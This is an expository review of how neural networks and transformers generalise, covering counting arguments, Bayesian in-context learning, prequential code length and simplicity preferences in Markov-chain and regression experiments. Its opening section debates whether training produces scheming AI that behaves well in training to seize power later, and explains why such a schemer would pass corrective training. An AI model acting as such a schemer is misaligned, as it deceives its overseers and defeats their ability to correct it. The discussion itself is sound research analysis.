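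Some reported effects may themselves come from shortcuts. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the models' misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers made the lengths similar, further training could switch the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

### Counting the goals that fit

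People have used similar reasoning to predict what goals an advanced AI might acquire. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training so that it can gain power later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that wants gold coins will do well, but so will one that wants paperclips, if it understands that it is in training and expects good performance to help it make paperclips later. The same applies to staples and countless other goals. According to the counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer, because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance.

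Carlsmith doubts the strict version of this argument because it assumes that every model that gets a high reward is equally likely. By analogy, someone in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for each Mexican one may still choose a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Carlsmith relies on a looser version, which says that the many routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously unless something in training works against it. He estimated a probability of about 25% that standard training would produce a scheming model, given that the model is goal-directed, somewhat more capable than humans, and aware that it is in training.

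Another argument for expecting schemers is that a schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, and SGD may favour simple goals. Carlsmith gives this argument little extra weight. Any capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and human values anyway, so a simpler goal saves only some of the information needed to pick out one concept. He guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do outweighs this saving.

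*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that the same kind of counting would predict that networks never generalise. It gives the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the training set. Nearly all of them fail on new problems, but the trained network generalised. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't use the number of possible functions to infer which one SGD will select, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

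Defenders of the argument reply that we should weight the possibilities by simplicity. More parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones, so a weighted count correctly predicts that networks generalise. Its prediction about scheming depends on how much more complex schemers are than non-schemers, which can't be worked out from the number of goals. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for each non-schemer goal. If every extra bit of complexity halves a model's probability and each schemer needs 100 more bits than the non-schemer, the two groups are equally likely. If each needs only 50 more bits, schemers are 2^50 times as likely, and if each needs 150 more, they are 2^50 times less likely.

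One defender argues that schemers need few extra bits as a group. The specification "pursue whatever goal the next bits describe" is short, and every setting of those bits adds to the group's total probability. A schemer must also be able to plan and deceive, but he thinks a powerful AI would have those abilities anyway. Critics can answer that using those abilities on every task still takes extra computation.

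Belrose and Pope also offer a less convincing parody of the simplicity argument. A network that overfits could output a constant on all new problems, which seems simpler than adding, but it must still get the training problems right. It could store the 992 answers, which takes about 14,000 bits, or contain the rule for addition and a way to recognise the training problems. Either option takes more bits than the addition rule alone. A schemer doesn't need such a list, because it works out each time which answer will earn a reward.

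Another problem is that the result of a count depends on how we describe the possibilities. A May 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. A commenter replies that friendly goals would be rare under almost any description that didn't build them in. The author answers that legs would also be rare among random sets of DNA, yet natural selection often produces them.

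### What the prior over functions can settle

The experiments with random weights rule out the strict counting argument if it relies on a uniform choice among the functions that fit the training data. They don't show whether schemers are more or less likely than other models, because they covered short strings and simple classifications, and no one has a comparable list of the functions that correspond to each goal. Models also usually acquire new behaviour in fine-tuning, which starts from trained weights rather than random ones.

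Belrose and Pope think the known biases count against scheming. Networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. However, a function can change sharply on rare inputs and still have a low average sensitivity. Suppose a function of 20 bits outputs 1 only when every bit is 1. Flipping a random bit of a random input changes its output about twice in a million tries. A preference for low average sensitivity would hardly penalise a model that behaves differently only in very rare situations.

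Training data can correct a wrong goal if the goal causes visible mistakes. In a 2023 study by Langosco and colleagues, a game-playing network learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a few per cent of training games fixed this. In terms of compression, those games were exceptions to the simpler rule of running right, and they justified the extra bits needed to describe the coin rule. Such exceptions wouldn't expose a successful schemer, because it would collect the coin in those games too. Carlsmith therefore sees an opportunity to correct the goal earlier in training, before a model understands that it is being trained, when pursuing the wrong goal still reduces its reward.

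## What does training on next-token prediction teach a model about learning from context?

A model's trained weights already contain the inductive bias it applies to examples in its input. Some of that bias comes from the architecture and some from next-token training. Under ideal conditions, we can say exactly what preference the training adds.

### The best predictor for a mixture of tasks

Suppose we train a model on sequences of coin flips, with a new coin for each sequence. We draw each coin's probability θ of landing on 1 uniformly between 0 and 1. Memorising old coins doesn't help, so to predict well the model has to estimate θ from the flips so far. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analyses this kind of training, known as memory-based meta-learning. The weights change slowly over many tasks, while the network's internal state adapts within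 each sequence.

In general, we draw a task τ with probability p(τ), and the task then generates a sequence x. The overall probability of x is

ξ(x) = Σ p(τ) τ(x),

where τ(x) is the probability that task τ produces x. If the model gives x the probability q(x), its expected total log loss is

H(ξ) + D(ξ‖q).

The average next-token loss is the sum of the entropy H(ξ) and the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(ξ‖q), where ξ is the pretraining distribution and q is the model's distribution. The entropy is the average loss of the best possible predictor and doesn't depend on the model's weights. The divergence is zero only if q equals ξ, so lowering the loss brings the model's predictions closer to ξ. Like the predictor in Solomonoff induction, ξ is a Bayesian mixture, but the prior of each task is its share of the pretraining distribution.

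For the coins, ξ is Laplace's rule. After n flips with k ones, the probability that the next flip is 1 is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The rule gives 1111 a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5, a loss of 2.32 bits. It gives 1010 a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/30, a loss of 4.91 bits. The table compares these losses with those of the best predictors for two other pretraining distributions.

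| Pretraining distribution | Loss on 1111 | Loss on 1010 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coins only | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Coins with θ drawn uniformly | 2.32 bits | 4.91 bits |
| Half such coins, half sequences that alternate, starting with 1 | 3.32 bits | 0.95 bits |

Both sequences follow an obvious pattern, but no coin in the second row produces 1010 more than one time in 16. Adding alternating sequences to the training data reverses the ranking with the same architecture, so the model has learned which patterns to prefer from its data. It will prefer short programs only if they are common among its training tasks, and relying on this preference in a new task assumes that the task resembles the earlier ones.

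According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), the result requires that some setting of the weights computes ξ and that training finds it. Neither is guaranteed, but small experiments have been encouraging. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained agents with exact Bayesian ones on prediction and gambling tasks. The two behaved alike, and one could approximately simulate the other's computations. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work found near-optimal prediction in both LSTMs and transformers.

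A document may have a hidden topic or style that a model can infer from its opening. In 2022, Xie and colleagues represented this as a hidden "concept" that governs how a sequence unfolds, and gave conditions under which a model trained on such sequences approximates Bayesian prediction on a prompt. Müller and colleagues argued in the same year that transformers can learn to do Bayesian inference.

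### Next-token loss as a code length

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, connect the same training objective to compression. As with the CIFAR10 labels, we can encode a dataset D by way of a model p, so that, up to a small constant,

K(D) ≤ K(p) − log₂ p(D).

An ideal Occam learner would choose the model that makes the right side smallest, but no program can compute K(p). Prequential coding gets round this by describing the learner in place of the model:

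1. Encode the first example with the learner's prediction before it has any data.
2. Train the learner on that example and encode the second example with the new prediction.
3. Train it on both examples, encode the third, and continue to the end of the dataset.

The receiver runs the same learner on the examples already decoded, so it can reproduce every prediction without receiving any trained model. If L(D; T) is the total number of bits when the learner is T, then, again up to a small constant,

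K(D) ≤ L(D; T) + K(T).

This total penalises complex models indirectly. A model that needs many examples to learn predicts poorly until then, and those poor predictions add to the total. After reading 1111, for instance, Laplace's rule gives another 1 a probability of 5/6. Encoding all four flips with that probability would take only 1.05 bits. The actual total was 2.32 bits, and the extra 1.27 bits come from the less accurate predictions made while learning that the coin favours ones.

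A sequence model's weights define the learner T, and its activations after i examples encode the model learned from those examples. The next-token loss summed over the sequence is then exactly the prequential code length L(D; T). Ordinary training therefore lowers the average code length over the training tasks, which favours weights that produce an accurate model from few examples.

### Experiments with regression and a code game

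Elmoznino and colleagues tested the argument on three kinds of task. In linear regression, the model had to predict a number from three inputs, with a little noise. In the sinusoid task, each function was a sum of three sine waves whose frequencies were the same in every task but whose heights varied. The third task came from Mastermind, a game about guessing a secret code. Each code had eight digits, each with six possible values. Each example gave a random guess, the number of digits that were right in both value and position, and the number that were right in value regardless of position. If the code is 05213424 and the guess is 02110204, the two numbers are 3 and 5. The model had to predict the two numbers for a new guess.

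For each kind of task, the experiments used transformers trained on 10,000 tasks of 1,000 examples each and tested on 100 new tasks. One version learned by next-token prediction. A control version had the same architecture, but its training loss covered only examples that were already in the context, so it minimised training error alone. Both versions had to compress the context into 128 numbers before predicting, so that the control couldn't just look up the answer.

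With short contexts, next-token training gave lower errors on all three kinds of task. The gap was small for linear regression and larger for sinusoids and Mastermind, and it widened on the sinusoid task when the researchers added input dimensions. With long contexts, the gap disappeared. This fits the compression argument, because a model's complexity makes up a smaller share of the total code length as the number of examples grows.

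In a further test, the network output the coefficients of a polynomial, which made the learned functions visible. The training functions were noisy straight lines or cubics, but the network could use much higher powers. Given 15 points, the control used the high powers to fit the noise, while the network trained on next-token prediction stayed close to the true curve. Both networks had the same training functions, so this is good evidence that the training objective matters. It is weaker evidence for a general preference for simplicity, because none of those functions contained high powers. If most of them had, a good next-token predictor would have learned to use high powers too.

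Another experiment changed which predictions counted towards the loss. The data came from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at each step and determines the probabilities of the next symbol. Some networks were trained on every prediction, and others only on those in the second half of each sequence. The second group made worse predictions from short contexts, but after about 100 symbols the two groups did not differ significantly. Learning from a few examples therefore depends partly on being trained to predict from few examples.

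The researchers also trained ordinary networks from random weights with a variant of SGD, using between 20 and 2,000 examples of a single task. These networks did worse than in-context learning when examples were scarce, even with weight decay or early stopping to discourage overfitting. The comparison favours the in-context learner because it had already trained on 10,000 related tasks. With more examples, the ordinary networks caught up, and on Mastermind they did better.

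Elmoznino and colleagues attribute the Mastermind result to underfitting, meaning the in-context learner failed to fit the examples it was given. They suggest two causes. A transformer must store what it learns from the context in its activations, which are far fewer than its weights. It also processes the context in a single pass, while SGD can go over the examples repeatedly until it fits them.

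The architecture also mattered, because a good objective doesn't ensure that a particular network can achieve a low loss on it. Among four designs, only a transformer without the 128-number bottleneck did well on Mastermind. On the hidden Markov data, that transformer did worse than two versions of Mamba, which updates a fixed-size state as it reads a sequence.

GPT-4o, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2024, did far worse on Mastermind than a small transformer trained on the game, and even worse than a rule that always predicted the label frequencies in the context. The prompt explained the game but told the model to reply with only two digits, so it couldn't write out any intermediate reasoning. The result is weak evidence about newer models that reason before they answer, but it shows that training on an enormous variety of text doesn't automatically give a short code length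 on an unfamiliar task.

### What the code length leaves out

The next-token loss equals L(D; T) and omits K(T), the length of the learner's own description. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that K(T) is close to zero for a short program such as SGD. But the description of a trained transformer includes all its weights, which could be enough to store an entire dataset. Such a learner would encode that dataset in almost no bits, so the low loss would not reflect the dataset's complexity. To avoid this, they measure the loss over many datasets, which are much harder to memorise.

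The dimensions of the smaller transformer imply a little over two million weights. Suppose each weight took only one bit to describe. An answer in Mastermind takes at most 6.3 bits, so we could list all 1,000 answers of one task in about 6,300 bits, and compressing that task could not save enough to make up for two million bits of weights. Shared between the 10,000 training tasks, however, the weights add only a little over 200 bits per task. We can therefore use the compression argument to draw some conclusions about the training tasks as a whole, but for a single new dataset it limits only K(D|T), the dataset's complexity relative to the trained model.

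"Simple" in this argument therefore means that something takes few bits to encode for a network with this training. Ebtekar and colleagues defend the same kind of relative simplicity. A network can prefer simple models in this sense and still prefer long programs, if long programs were common in its training tasks.

Elmoznino and colleagues argue that their account is more general than the Bayesian one because it doesn't need a well-defined distribution over tasks. They also object that the Bayesian account can explain any result after the fact by assuming a suitable prior. This objection is reasonable, especially since some models trained on many tasks predict as if their prior were broader than their training distribution. But Elmoznino and colleagues explain success on unfamiliar tasks by suggesting that the learner may have suitable inductive biases, which are just as easy to assume after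 the fact. When there is a distribution over tasks, the ideal learner is the same under both accounts, because the Bayesian mixture ξ has the shortest expected prequential code length.

### Training on the output of random programs

If a model's preferences come from its training tasks, we could give it a preference for short programs by training it on the output of random programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors*. The best predictor for such data is the mixture used in Solomonoff induction.

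No one can generate this data exactly, because some programs never stop. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore limit the length of the programs, the number of steps they run and the length of their output. They prove that the frequencies in the data approach Solomonoff's prior as the limits and the number of samples grow. A network that minimises the loss would also approach the prior, if it could represent the prior and training could find the right weights. The researchers call both assumptions unrealistic.

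In practice, they used a language with seven instructions and ran each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. Each program could output at most 256 symbols, from an alphabet of 17. Changing the probabilities of the instructions gave 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that mild changes like this keep the prior universal, although it then corresponds to a different universal computer. They trained five architectures in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences.

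Solomonoff induction isn't computable, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper bound on its loss. They calculated this bound for each sequence from the program that had generated it, after removing redundant instructions. The bound is −log₂ of the program's probability, because Solomonoff induction never needs more bits than this to encode the sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than the bound, although they never had access to the programs. But the researchers describe the bound as loose, so this result doesn't show that the networks came close to Solomonoff induction. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict.

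Another experiment compared trained networks with an exact Bayesian predictor. The networks were trained on sequences of bits in which the probability of the next bit depended on a varying number of previous bits. An algorithm called Context Tree Weighting computes the Bayesian prediction for such data, and the largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched it. On sequences four times as long as those in training, however, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs kept predicting well.

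Training only on random programs also helped somewhat with other tasks. Transformers became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and LSTMs transferred best to the sequences of bits. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that random programs needn't resemble the tasks people care about, and that text has an advantage here because people wrote it. They don't claim that their networks are universal predictors, and by Putnam's argument no network that a computer can run could be one.

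### Small average errors and rare tasks

Even a well-trained network only approximates the Bayesian mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask which guarantees survive if its expected total loss is η bits above the minimum. They measure error by adding up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true ones over a whole sequence. For a task with a share w of the pretraining distribution, they prove that this total is at most about

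1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The log₂(1/w) term comes from having to identify the task, and the η/w term comes from the approximation. The table gives both for η = 0.01 bits.

| Task's share of training, w | log₂(1/w) | η/w |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| One in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| One in a million | 20 | 10,000 |

The proof that the bound can't be much improved constructs a predictor that matches the Bayesian mixture except after one rare opening of a sequence of bits. Suppose the mixture gives this opening a probability of one in a million, and the predictor gives even odds for each of the 10,000 bits that follow it. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit to the loss, but only one sequence in a million has the opening, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. On a task that always starts with this opening, however, the predictor gives even odds for 10,000 bits in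 a row.

Under Solomonoff's prior, w is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the task's complexity, so the worst-case penalty grows exponentially with complexity. But the approximation adds at most 0.69η to the average error when tasks are weighted by their frequency in training. Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why language models have strong average scores but can fail badly on rare tasks. GPT-4o's failure at Mastermind fits this pattern, but it could have other causes. The theorem gives the worst case for a predictor with a small average loss, and a real network's errors needn't fall where they do the most damage. We also can't directly measure η or w for models trained on text.

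Li and Teng extend the result to families of related tasks. If a family makes up a share λ of training, the average extra error on it is at most of the order log₂(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare each task is. Adding examples from a neglected family therefore improves the guarantee for the whole family, provided η stays the same. A change of programming language can weaken the guarantee much more. If translating between two languages takes c bits, the guarantee contains a term of the order 4^c × η. With the 60-bit constant from the earlier example of two languages, 4^c is about 10^36. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, and say that they checked and revised all of them.

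### Do language models predict like Bayesians?

For some data, we can test whether a model's predictions are consistent with Bayesian prediction without knowing the prior. If the order of the examples carries no information, as with flips of a single coin, a Bayesian predictor that knows this must have the martingale property, which means that its average prediction can't change when it adds its own guesses to the data.

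After 111, for example, Laplace's rule gives another 1 a probability of 4/5. Suppose the rule generates the fourth flip itself before predicting the fifth. With probability 4/5 it generates a 1, and then it gives a 1 on the fifth flip a probability of 5/6. With probability 1/5 it generates a 0, and then it gives a 1 a probability of 4/6. The weighted average is again 4/5. For a predictor that always gives a 90% chance of repeating the last flip, the probability of a 1 would fall from 90% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, although the predictor has received no new data.

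Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to six models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model 50 coin flips and let it generate more. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more common over 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property in the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian predictions in other tests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version that used sentences describing patients' symptoms and diseases.

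Falck and colleagues also measured how much the models' uncertainty shrank as they received more flips. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than Bayesian inference predicts. They conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

This conclusion is right for the hypothesis they tested, that the models treat such data as having no meaningful order. But the derivation at the start of this section predicts otherwise for an ideal model, because its prior is the pretraining distribution, and order matters a great deal in most text. A model with that prior might reasonably assign some probability to a string of zeros and ones containing a pattern, or ending soon. Falck and colleagues also note that small errors build up. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over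 100. They suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin flips. After such training, the model's prior no longer comes only from the pretraining distribution.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models fail these tests but ask how many bits the failures add to the loss. Suppose a model gives the next symbol a probability of 60% when the examples come in one order and 80% when they come in another. Its average loss over the two orders is 0.529 bits. If we averaged the probabilities first, the loss would be 0.515 bits, so the inconsistency adds only about 0.015 bits.

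The researchers measured the total difference from Bayesian prediction in two versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from 2024. The table gives the extra loss per prediction after 256 examples, when they mixed the models' probabilities with 1% uniform guessing.

| Data | 7 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.020 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Four possible symbols | 0.039 bits | 0.022 bits |

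After 256 examples, however, counting how often each symbol has occurred gives almost the same predictions as Bayesian inference, so these figures can't distinguish the two. Short contexts are more informative, because a rule that uses the observed frequencies gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet appeared. In these contexts, Qwen2.5's predictions, averaged over different orders of the examples, stayed within 0.2 bits of the Bayesian ones, but this rules out only that crude rule. Chlon and colleagues also count Laplace's rule as a non-Bayesian alternative, although it is exactly the Bayesian prediction for a coin with a uniform prior on its bias.

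On a harder task, the smaller model had to continue a list of number pairs that followed a noisy linear rule. Its extra loss on the next digit fell from 0.39 bits after 25 pairs to 0.13 bits after 100. With two input numbers instead of one, the extra loss was still 0.32 bits after 100 examples. The models were therefore close to Bayesian prediction on very simple data and further from it on regression. A low average loss also doesn't make individual predictions reliable. Falck and colleagues give the example of a company asking a model to fill in the missing results of a drug trial, where the difference between 60% and 80% could decide whether the trial continues.

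## Which hypothesis does a model choose when several fit the examples in its context?

The examples in a prompt often fit several hypotheses. A model that predicts like the Bayesian mixture of its training tasks weights each hypothesis partly by how common it was in training. It also gives more weight to narrow hypotheses than to flexible ones, even when both were equally common. This preference follows from the rules of probability, so it doesn't require an explicit penalty for complexity.

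### What flexibility costs

Suppose half of a model's training sequences come from a fair coin, and the other half come from coins with a bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The "unknown bias" hypothesis is more flexible because it includes the fair coin as a special case. The table gives the probability of each sequence of four flips.

| Sequences | How many | Fair coin: each | Unknown bias: each |
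|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 and 1111 | 2 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| Three of one symbol and one of the other | 8 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| Two of each | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |

The probabilities that each hypothesis assigns to the 16 sequences sum to 1. The unknown-bias hypothesis assigns 40% to 0000 and 1111 together, which leaves less for the balanced sequences. After 1010, the fair coin is therefore 1.9 times as probable as an unknown bias, although a bias of exactly one half would fit the data just as well. After 1111, the unknown bias is 3.2 times as probable as the fair coin.

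For a family of hypotheses with adjustable parameters θ, the probability of the data X is an average over all the parameter settings:

P(X) = ∫ P(X | θ) p(θ) dθ,

where p(θ) is the prior density. The average is low if only a small share of the settings fit the data well. After n observations, the data typically narrow each parameter down to a range proportional to 1/√n, so each extra parameter divides the average by roughly √n. Taking logarithms gives an approximation that Schwarz published in 1978:

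ln P(X) ≈ ln P(X | best θ) − (k/2) ln n,

where k is the number of parameters. Singular learning theory gave the same kind of trade-off earlier, with λ in place of k/2.

### A worked case with Markov chains

In a Markov chain of order k, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols. An order-1 chain over the symbols 0 and 1 has two free parameters: the probability of a 1 after a 0 and after a 1. An order-3 chain has eight, one for each pattern from 000 to 111. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols don't affect the probability of the next.

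Suppose the best chain of each order fits 100 symbols equally well. The six extra parameters add a penalty of 6 × ½ ln 100, or about 13.8, so the approximation favours the order-1 family by a factor of e^13.8, about a million to one.

This figure is much too high for so short a sequence, because the approximation leaves out terms that don't grow with n. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, give an exact formula for a parameter with a uniform prior. A particular sequence of n₁ ones and n₀ zeros has probability

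n₁! n₀! / (n₁ + n₀ + 1)!

In an example with 96 predictions, each three-symbol pattern occurs 12 times and is followed by 0 six times and by 1 six times. In the order-3 family, each of the eight patterns contributes a factor of 6!6!/13!, or 1/12,012. In the order-1 family, each of the two symbols contributes 24!24!/49!. Multiplying the factors within each family and comparing the products gives exact odds of about 174 to 1 in favour of order 1, whereas the approximation gives about 885,000 to 1. With ten times as many observations in the same proportions, the exact odds are about 117,000 to 1. The simpler family wins either way, but with short contexts the size of its advantage depends heavily on the details of the calculation.

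With enough data, the preference reverses if accurate prediction requires a longer memory. The approximate penalty for six parameters is 3 log₂ n bits. If knowing the last three symbols saves 0.1 bits per prediction, the saving after 100 symbols is 10 bits, which is less than the penalty of about 20. After 1,000 symbols, the saving is 100 bits and the penalty is about 30.

### Transformers trained on simple and complex chains

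*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested whether transformers behave this way. Each training sequence came from a new random Markov chain on three symbols, which was order 1 or order 3 with equal probability. An order-1 chain had 6 free parameters and an order-3 chain had 54. The transformer learned to predict the next symbol and was not given the order.

An ideal predictor for this training would average two estimates, weighted by the posterior probability of each order. The order-1 estimate is based on how often each symbol has followed the current symbol, and the order-3 estimate is based on how often each symbol has followed the last three symbols. The researchers gave the trained transformer sequences of 300 symbols from new chains and measured how far its predictions were from each estimate. The predictions matched the order-1 estimate on order-1 chains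 and the order-3 estimate on order-3 chains. The pattern was the same with orders 1 and 2.

On an order-1 chain, the order-1 and order-3 estimates both approach the true probabilities as the sequence grows, so accurate predictions alone do not show which estimate the model is using. The two can be told apart in a sequence of 300 symbols, because each of the 27 three-symbol patterns appears only about 11 times on average, which makes the order-3 estimate noisy. The transformer's predictions stayed close to the order-1 estimate at every length tested and were furthest from the order-3 estimate in short contexts, where the noise is worst.

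Deora and colleagues also trained transformers only on order-3 chains. Given an order-1 sequence, these models still followed the order-3 estimate. The architecture and training method were the same, so they aren't enough to produce the preference for the simpler chain. The training data must also include order-1 chains as a separate kind of task.

The mixed-trained model's results on chains of order 2 and order 4, which it had never seen, support this reading. On order-4 chains, it used the order-3 estimate. On order-2 chains, it made no clear choice, unlike on the orders it had trained on. Its predictions were about equally close to the order-2 and order-3 estimates, although order 2 would be the simplest sufficient hypothesis.

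The table summarises how other changes affected the results.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Very small transformer (30 numbers to represent each symbol) | It learned the order-1 estimate but never the order-3 one |
| Larger transformers | They learned both estimates, and in fewer training steps |
| Order-1 share of training varied from 10% to 90% | The model learned the order-1 estimate even at 10%, but had more trouble with order 3 as the order-1 share rose |
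| Larger training batches | They partly made up for a shortage of order-3 sequences |
| LSTMs instead of transformers | They needed much more capacity to pick the right order |

The result at 10% helps to separate the effect of simplicity from that of frequency. Order-3 chains were nine times as common as order-1 chains in that training set, yet the model still used the simpler estimate on order-1 sequences. Bayesian comparison predicts this. In the two-symbol case above, prior odds of 9:1 against order 1 would reduce the final odds in favour of order 1 from 174:1 to about 19:1. Order-3 chains have more parameters, so their larger share of training is spread more thinly, and a particular order-1 chain can still have more weight.

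### Regression, grammars and GPT-4

The regression version had 10 or 20 inputs. In complex tasks every input had a random weight, while in simple tasks the second half of the inputs had a weight of zero. Suppose there are ten inputs and seven examples without noise. If only the first five inputs matter, the examples determine all five weights. If all ten might matter, infinitely many settings fit, so the researchers used the one with the smallest sum of squared weights as a comparison. Both solutions fit the seven examples exactly but give different predictions on new inputs. On simple tasks, the transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the five-weight solution than to those of the ten-weight one.

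Seven examples labelled using ten random weights would almost never fit a five-weight solution, so a predictor that accounts for both kinds of task can identify the right one with near certainty. A transformer trained only on complex tasks again did not favour the simpler solution. The main experiment introduced inputs gradually during training, which might have favoured simple solutions, but a transformer trained without this schedule reached the same result more slowly.

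Deora and colleagues found similar behaviour with two small grammars. In the test sequences, the simple grammar produced only the strings "ab" and "ba", while the complex one also produced "aa" and "bb". After a series of strings from the simple grammar, the transformer predicted that a "b" would follow an "a", although the complex grammar, with suitable probabilities, could have produced the same series. The transformer did this less reliably when the context was very short.

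They also tested GPT-4, whose training they did not control. Each example was a string of five to seven bits with a label. The simple rule set the label to the first bit, and the complex rule set it to the majority value of three chosen bits. When both rules fitted every example, GPT-4 mostly followed the simple rule on inputs where the two disagreed. When the examples contradicted the simple rule, its answers agreed more with the complex rule, and the researchers conclude that it had switched to that rule.

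This second conclusion doesn't follow from the design they describe. The label differed from the first bit in all those examples, so the rule "reverse the first bit" also fitted them. That rule gave the same answers as the majority rule on the test inputs, so GPT-4 may have used it instead. The first result stands, but it comes from only 50 prompts per setting and one pair of rules, so it can't show whether GPT-4 favoured the copying rule because it is simple or because copying is common in text.

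### Finding hidden structure

Choosing between two known orders is easier than discovering how a sequence is organised. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences in which each of 16 tokens stood for a hidden pair. One part had two possible values and the other eight, and each part followed its own order-1 chain. The assignment of tokens to pairs changed with every sequence.

A predictor that ignores the pairs has to learn a 16-by-16 table of probabilities with 240 free parameters, whereas the two hidden chains have only 58 in total. Identifying the right assignment among about 259 million takes less than 28 bits, and the bits saved by learning fewer parameters soon exceed that.

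The best possible predictor is given the process that generates the sequences, but not the current sequence's assignment or probabilities. Feder and Urbanke computed its predictions exactly by summing over all the assignments. The table compares it with two independently trained transformers of each size. "Extra loss" is the loss above that of a predictor given both the assignment and the probabilities.

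| Predictor | Extra loss per token after 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 bits |
| Transformers with two layers | 0.143 and 0.134 bits |
| Transformers with eight layers | 0.040 and 0.040 bits |
| Best Bayesian predictor | 0.038 bits |

The small transformers did slightly worse than a predictor that ignores the structure, while the large ones came within about 0.002 bits of the optimum. The large models also trained on four times as many sequences, so their advantage could come from size, training or both.

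In another experiment, each sequence came from one of three families, and the model had to infer the family from the tokens. After four tokens, a two-layer model's predictions were within about 0.02 bits of the Bayesian mixture's, and a four-layer model's were within about 0.005 bits.

Feder and Urbanke then used the Bayesian predictor to forecast how transformers would behave under conditions they had not trained on. In one test, the models had learned 64 tokens that stood for pairs under a fixed assignment, and the researchers shuffled the tokens. An ordinary order-1 chain over 64 tokens could eventually fit the new data, but the best predictor for the original training doesn't include that hypothesis. For one setting, the theory predicted a permanent extra loss of 2.24 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor's loss was 2.30 bits and the transformer's was 2.31. Both kept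 applying the original assignment, however much contrary evidence the context contained.

In another test, the researchers replaced the transition probabilities of one or both parts of the pairs after 256 tokens. Replacing both should add exactly twice as much loss as replacing one, and after 1,024 tokens the measured extra loss was 0.350 bits, compared with a prediction of 0.345. A further test examined the transformers' predictions after a token that had just appeared for the first time. When all the tokens in a sequence shared a tendency to be followed by certain others, the transformers used it, and their losses were within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor's. Without a shared tendency, their predictions were almost uniform.

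These forecasts are stronger evidence than a low average loss, because a network could match the Bayesian predictor in training and still react differently to a change. But the sources were artificial, with at most 64 symbols, and the largest transformer had 26 million weights. Feder and Urbanke also point out that similar losses don't prove that a network calculates posterior probabilities internally.

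### Simple rules or familiar ones?

Nobody knows the full mix of training tasks for language models trained on text, so it is harder to tell why these models favour one rule over another. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020, on number sequences built from small arithmetic expressions. The expressions could use addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i, counting from zero. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest expression that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as complexity increased, and the largest model gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller ones did.

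That pattern resembles Solomonoff's prior, but a model that had only learned which sequences are common would probably show a similar pattern, because people write out even numbers and squares far more often than sequences with long formulas.

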